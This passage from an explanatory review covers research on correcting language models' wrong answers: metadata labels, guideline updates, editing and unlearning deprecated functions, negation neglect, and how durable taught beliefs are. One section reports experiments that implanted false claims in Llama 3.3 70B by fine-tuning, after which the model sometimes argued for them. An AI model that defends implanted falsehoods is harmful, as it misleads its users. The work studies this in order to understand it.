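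The score on TruthfulQA, the most relevant of the ten tests, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence because, with 817 questions, the difference between two independent scores has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and the researchers trained each model only once. Ordinary training on more text also raised the score, to 37.8%.

Labels had a larger effect when the researchers put them in the prompt. On a test of common knowledge, the MeCo model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when they followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when they followed that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Without an address, it scored 54.7%. In the remedy example, labels would not change how many documents say "works", but a formal label in the prompt would bring out the answer most common among the formal documents, much as a formally worded question does.

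Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several labels using a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows average scores on nine tests, with no labels in the prompts and either zero or five solved examples.

| Label in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
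| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Site name, using MeCo | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When tested with five examples in the prompt, the model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but its final score was only about one point higher. Quality scores and topics did not help, and adding them to the addresses removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different text, models and test software.

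The result for quality scores depended on how precise they were. In the first study, the scores were whole numbers and the collection had already excluded pages below 3, so the label could distinguish only three levels. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used scores with one decimal place. Training with these scores on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion, as training with full addresses had. The paper also tested parts of the address. The site name alone gave an average of 47.2%, the rest of the address 46.9% and the full address 47.7%. The benefit therefore comes partly from the page's topic, which the end of an address often indicates, as well as from who published it.

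At least one developer has labeled the training documents for a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes adding each document's type, language, domain and source to the start of its text. The stated purpose is to make training more efficient by making the text easier to predict, which is a different aim from making the model trust some sources more than others.

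### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a possible reason why labels helped only with longer prompts. They trained models on sequences from artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules and two versions of each level, making 32 combinations. Half of the training sequences had labels showing which versions had produced them. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

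| Levels labelled in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

A model trained without labels has to work out from the text itself which rules apply. A model that often gets this information from a label has less practice at this. Measurements of the models' internal activity support this explanation. After five tokens, models trained with detailed labels identified the rules no better than chance, but they caught up on longer prompts.

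A chatbot is unlikely to fail so completely, because real questions contain more clues than five tokens of an artificial grammar. Fan and colleagues' experiment found a smaller effect that is probably closer to practice: web addresses helped when the prompt included five examples, but hardly at all when it included none. Labels still seem unlikely to help with a short question such as "Does saw palmetto work?" unless the software adds one to the prompt.

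### Labels and competing answers

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the closest test to a conflict question. It covers questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. Models often give one dominant country's answer for every country, even if they have also learned the other countries' answers.

The researchers trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They asked each of 1,700 questions twice, with a different country's label in the prompt each time. They counted how often changing the label moved the model towards the right local answer in both cases.

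| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion weights | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Both models had labels in the prompt, so the difference between the columns is the benefit of also training with labels. It was only 1.7 to 2.8 points, and the researchers trained each model once. Naming the country in the prompt accounted for most of the switching. Even the better model failed to switch on about three-quarters of the pairs. As in the other studies, web addresses provided most of the useful information, and labels could not make up for missing text about a region.

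Unlike conflict questions, these questions have two correct answers, each in its own country. A model only has to learn where each answer applies, not that one source is better than another. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the same design for publication dates and types of source. Researchers could ask the same question about saw palmetto with a medical journal's label, with a supplement shop's label and with no label. If training with labels improved only the answer given with the journal's label, the software would have to add that label to every medical question. If it also improved the unlabelled answer, the model would have learned to give the journal more weight even without the label.

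## Can later training replace the common answer with the correct one?

Changing the pretraining text means training a new model, so developers often try to correct an existing one. Further training can replace a particular answer almost every time on the prompts used for training. The correction works less often in new contexts, and some methods badly damage the model's other abilities.

The training a developer needs to do depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose a chatbot recommends saw palmetto. If it can report Cochrane's conclusion when asked about the review by name, the developer only has to make it give that conclusion more often. If it never learned the conclusion, the developer has to teach it. The old recommendation may survive in either case, so the developer may also want to weaken it directly.

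### Expressing, adding and removing an answer

Preference training suits a model that already holds the correct answer. It uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss is

−ln σ(*β*[ln(*P*(c)/*P*₀(c)) − ln(*P*(m)/*P*₀(m))])

where c is the correct answer, m is the myth, *P*₀ is the model's probability before training and *P* its probability now. The constant *β* sets how strongly training reacts to a change, and σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If a model starts with 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the myth, the loss is 0.693. If training moves these to 0.7 and 0.3, with a *β* of 1, the loss falls to 0.251. It depends only on how the two answers change relative to each other, so it can also fall when both become less probable.

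Somebody has to decide which answer is better, and raters who believe the myth would strengthen it. A developer could save money by marking the model's most frequent answer as the better one, but on a conflict question this would reinforce the common answer.

Fine-tuning on corrected text can add a fact that the model lacks. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so it works by supplying many new statements of the correct view. Editing changes selected weights so that a given prompt produces the new answer instead of the old one. Unlearning lowers the probability of the old answer but usually doesn't specify a replacement.

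These boundaries are not strict. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites an earlier study that used DPO to teach models about changed functions. This training raised the similarity of their code to the correct code from 32.68 to 44.95 on a 100-point scale, but preference methods such as DPO took two to three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training on current cancer guidelines

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, used guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether each current recommendation was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded what it would recommend instead and how the two recommendations differed. The training therefore contrasted current guidelines with the model's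 own answers, which may not have come from older guidelines.

Another model turned these contrasts into exercises in four formats, all based on the same 2,530 patient cases. Three formats covered one patient at a time. In the fourth, called extended matching, several similar patients shared one list of possible answers, and the task was to choose the right recommendation for each patient.

The researchers then tested how well the model determined the cancer's stage under current rules in 1,992 cases. To see what the training had damaged, they used HealthBench Professional, a test based on real conversations between clinicians and chatbots.

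| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple selection | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Filling in blanks | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
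| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Extended matching beat short answers by only 2.1 points on the stage alone, but by 7.5 points when the reasoning also had to be right. A plausible reason is that extended matching makes the model work out which patients each recommendation applies to. Models given a new guideline in their prompt often failed at this.

The two editing methods cut the general score by more than half. Basic retrieval also lowered it, but retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so that drop can't come from lost knowledge. The added passages may have interfered with the model's answers.

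These gains provide little evidence about superseded advice in particular. Using an earlier staging rule would have changed the answer in only 2.5% of the test cases, or about 50. Extended matching raised accuracy on those cases from 56% to 62%, or about three more correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also show that an outdated test can make a successful update look like a failure. They tested extended matching on MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark. It raised the score on the liver cancer questions from 63.1% to 82.1%, and 92.2% of those questions still matched current guidelines. It lowered the score on questions about the most common type of lung cancer from 32.7% to 23.2%, but only 43.8% of those still matched.

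### Editing deprecated functions

Software allows a cleaner test because each deprecated function has a named replacement. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* compared ten editing methods on three coding models with 1.3 billion to 3 billion weights. It used more than 3,000 prompts on which a model had chosen the deprecated function in all three attempts.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The first three columns show how often the model used the recommended function on the edited prompt, on the same code reworded, and on different code that had also led it to the deprecated function. The last column shows how often its choice of function in unrelated code stayed the same.

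| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | New context | Unrelated code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Automatic replacement | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

GRACE stores each correction in a separate memory and applies it when a prompt is similar enough to the original. It nearly always corrected the model's answer to the original prompt, but the model used the old function again when the code was reworded. Testing only the original prompts would not have revealed this.

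AdaLoRA trains small sets of added weights throughout the model. Its corrections carried over better, but it changed about half of the unrelated completions. So the researchers developed AdaLoRA-L, which leaves alone the layers that matter for every function and edits only those that matter most for the one being corrected. AlphaEdit hardly worked. Its developers designed it for facts with a clear subject and object, while many different pieces of code can lead to the same function.

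In automatic replacement, a program looks for deprecated names in the code the model writes, swaps in the new name and lets the model continue from there, without changing the model itself. This method did best in new contexts, where it got the whole line right 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.4% for AdaLoRA-L. On the edited prompts, AdaLoRA-L got the whole line right 63.9% of the time, compared with 22.8% for automatic replacement. AdaLoRA-L's editing may have taught the model particular lines more than how to use the new function.

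A program can detect outdated answers about software because deprecated functions have fixed names. The claim that saw palmetto works can be worded in thousands of ways, so a list of forbidden phrases would miss most of them.

### Making a model unlearn a function

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* tested eight unlearning methods on more than 7,000 cases built from the same pairs of functions. The best compromise was gradient difference, which minimises

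loss on code to keep − loss on code with the deprecated function

Lowering the first term preserves completions that the model already produced without the deprecated function. The minus sign makes training push the model away from the deprecated code.

The next table again shows Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, but in contexts that were not part of the training. The last column is the share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a general programming test.

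| Method | Used deprecated function | Used recommended function | Unrelated code unchanged | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.0% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 12.9% | 28.1% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| Random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.7% | 86.2% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

Negative preference optimisation resembles DPO but uses only the bad answers. The random-label method trains the model to continue each prompt with unrelated text. This training removed nearly every deprecated function, but also almost all of the model's programming ability.

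Removing an old answer doesn't ensure that the recommended one replaces it. In another model, StarCoder2, gradient difference cut use of the deprecated functions from 28.1% to 3.8%, while use of the recommended ones rose only from 14.5% to 15.1%. This may be acceptable in code, where another function can often solve the problem. In medicine, a chatbot that no longer recommended saw palmetto might suggest another herb that has no better evidence behind it.

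The results for AdaLoRA-L conflict with the earlier ones. In the editing study, it left 88.1% of unrelated completions unchanged and barely affected HumanEval scores. In the unlearning study, it left 43.0% unchanged and reduced the HumanEval score to nearly zero. Three researchers worked on both studies. The number of edits could explain the difference, since the editing study reports the side effects of single edits, while the unlearning study describes its editing as large-scale. Until someone tests this by varying the number of edits, the earlier figures are a poor basis for predicting how hundreds of corrections would affect a model.

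Functions deprecated after a model's knowledge cutoff were harder to unlearn than those deprecated before it. After gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used the deprecated function in 16.0% of its completions for the later group and 3.5% for the earlier group. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. The training text may have contained signs that the earlier group was going out of use, but it could not have contained official notice of the later deprecations. The later groups had only three and seven functions, so this result is tentative.

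Frequency does not seem to explain the differences between libraries. After unlearning, Qwen2.5-Coder still produced deprecated SciPy functions in 21.2% of completions and deprecated TensorFlow functions in 2.4%. But deprecated functions were less common for SciPy than for TensorFlow in the public code that Wang, Huang and colleagues collected in 2024.

### Corrections that repeat the myth

If a developer tries to correct a myth by fine-tuning a model on articles that state the myth and warn that it is false, the model can learn to assert the myth. Researchers call this negation neglect.

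This may be because the training loss rewards the model for predicting every word of a document. If a 500-word article opens with a ten-word warning, the other 490 words may still present the claim as true. The model could in principle learn that such text appears only after a warning. But if every training document about the claim has the warning, the model has no examples of what to write about the claim without one.

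The wording of the warning seems to matter. gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran informal fine-tuning experiments after reading a paper on negation neglect. A plain statement that the document below was false had little effect on the models. They adopted the false claims significantly less when the document was attributed to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert denied it in a passage of about the same length. gabeorosan suggests this is because these framings appear more often in ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues also found that labelling documents as false weakened belief only in the most implausible claims, and popular health myths are rarely that implausible.

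Models have a related difficulty with negation in prompts. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked for a city that is *not* the capital of Spain. When models did handle the negation, some of their components suppressed the original answer while others promoted a favourite alternative, such as Paris. These experiments did not involve training on negated text, so they do not explain negation neglect, but they are another reason to avoid relying on the word "not" alone.

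Corrective text should therefore state the correct answer throughout, as in "in the best trials, men on saw palmetto and men on placebo had almost the same symptoms". It should also include the questions people ask, each followed by the correct answer. Repeating a seller's claims under a warning label is riskier. This advice follows from the results but still needs a direct test on health myths.

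Refutations on the web can still be useful. A good fact-check refutes the myth throughout and usually gives the correct answer. The risky documents are those in which everything supports the claim except a warning that it is false.

### Does the correction survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly Llama 3.3 70B held 24 false claims they had introduced by prompting, editing or fine-tuning. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

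Under this pressure, the model often abandoned claims introduced through a prompt, and editing with AlphaEdit rarely produced a coherent belief in the first place. Claims taught by fine-tuning on many varied documents were much more durable, and the model usually kept them and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Varying the documents made little difference to its answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven after learning a false baking temperature.

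Training only partly established less plausible claims. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it had evidently kept the old answer. Pham and colleagues likewise found that models trained on two versions of a biography kept both.

The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training predicted well how effective the training would be. A correction should therefore be easier to establish if the model already assigns it some probability, as with a conclusion it can report but seldom gives unprompted. However, these experiments replaced true beliefs with false ones. Replacing a myth with the truth could be easier, because the truth fits better with what else the model has learned, but the researchers did not test this.

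A model can be easy to mislead even about a fact it always gets right. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

They proposed checking related facts to find out which answers are fragile. A model that knows who held an office should also know something about that person's career. Their score is

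*p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

where *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same rates for *m* related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but gets four related ones right 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, its score is 0.60.

Answers with high scores held up better. Under mild pressure from other agents, Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.0% of its accuracy on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and 25.7% on the 35% with the lowest. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually helped, while asking it to reason step by step sometimes made things worse. Larger models in the same family still had a gap between high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

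Newly taught facts were especially fragile. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B did not know and taught them in three ways:

| Training | No pressure | Other agents disagree | Misleading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the question and answer | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Questions with supporting information | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Consistency across contexts | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

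The third method trains a copy of a model already trained on rewordings to give the same answer when related or irrelevant text surrounds the question. It resembles the fine-tuning that trained Gemma to give less weight to repeated tables. With 100 facts, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points, but the improvement under pressure is much larger.

The researchers acknowledge that this training could also reinforce a model's errors against corrective evidence. A model that has learned to keep its answer regardless of the surrounding text may ignore a new guideline as readily as a false claim. To avoid this, a developer would have to include training examples where the model should change its answer as well as ones where it should keep it.

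### Using a new fact beyond the training question

A corrected answer is most useful if the model can also draw conclusions from it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts about invented people. They first had a small Qwen model memorise pairs, such as a mother and child, joined by a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned it on half the pairs with an ordinary question in place of the symbol. Across five kinds of fact, the model averaged 76% accuracy on the other half, which it had seen only with the symbol.

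Inference was much harder. When the model had to reverse a relation and name the child instead of the mother, its accuracy was 1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 26% after the two-stage method, and 100% with the fact in the prompt. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy was 36% after the two-stage method and 95% with both facts in the prompt. A model could therefore learn that a drug is unsafe with kidney disease and still fail to apply this to a patient whose records describe the disease in other terms. Putting a guideline in the prompt might let it make the connection.

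New training can also leave old associations intact. In another test, Wu and colleagues taught the model harmful statements about some of the mothers and children. The model extended these to the remaining pairs but still answered the original questions correctly. The old and new statements could both be true, so the test doesn't show which answer the model would give if they conflicted.

Teaching a model new facts may also encourage it to make up answers. Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar answer rewards the model for stating something its weights do not yet support, which could make it guess more readily on other questions. Wu and colleagues found that their training affected recall of existing facts of the same kinds but not of unrelated ones. That is reassuring about forgetting, but it does not measure whether the model makes up more answers. A developer could check for this by asking about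 nonexistent people and products before and after the training and counting how often the model invents an answer instead of saying it does not know.
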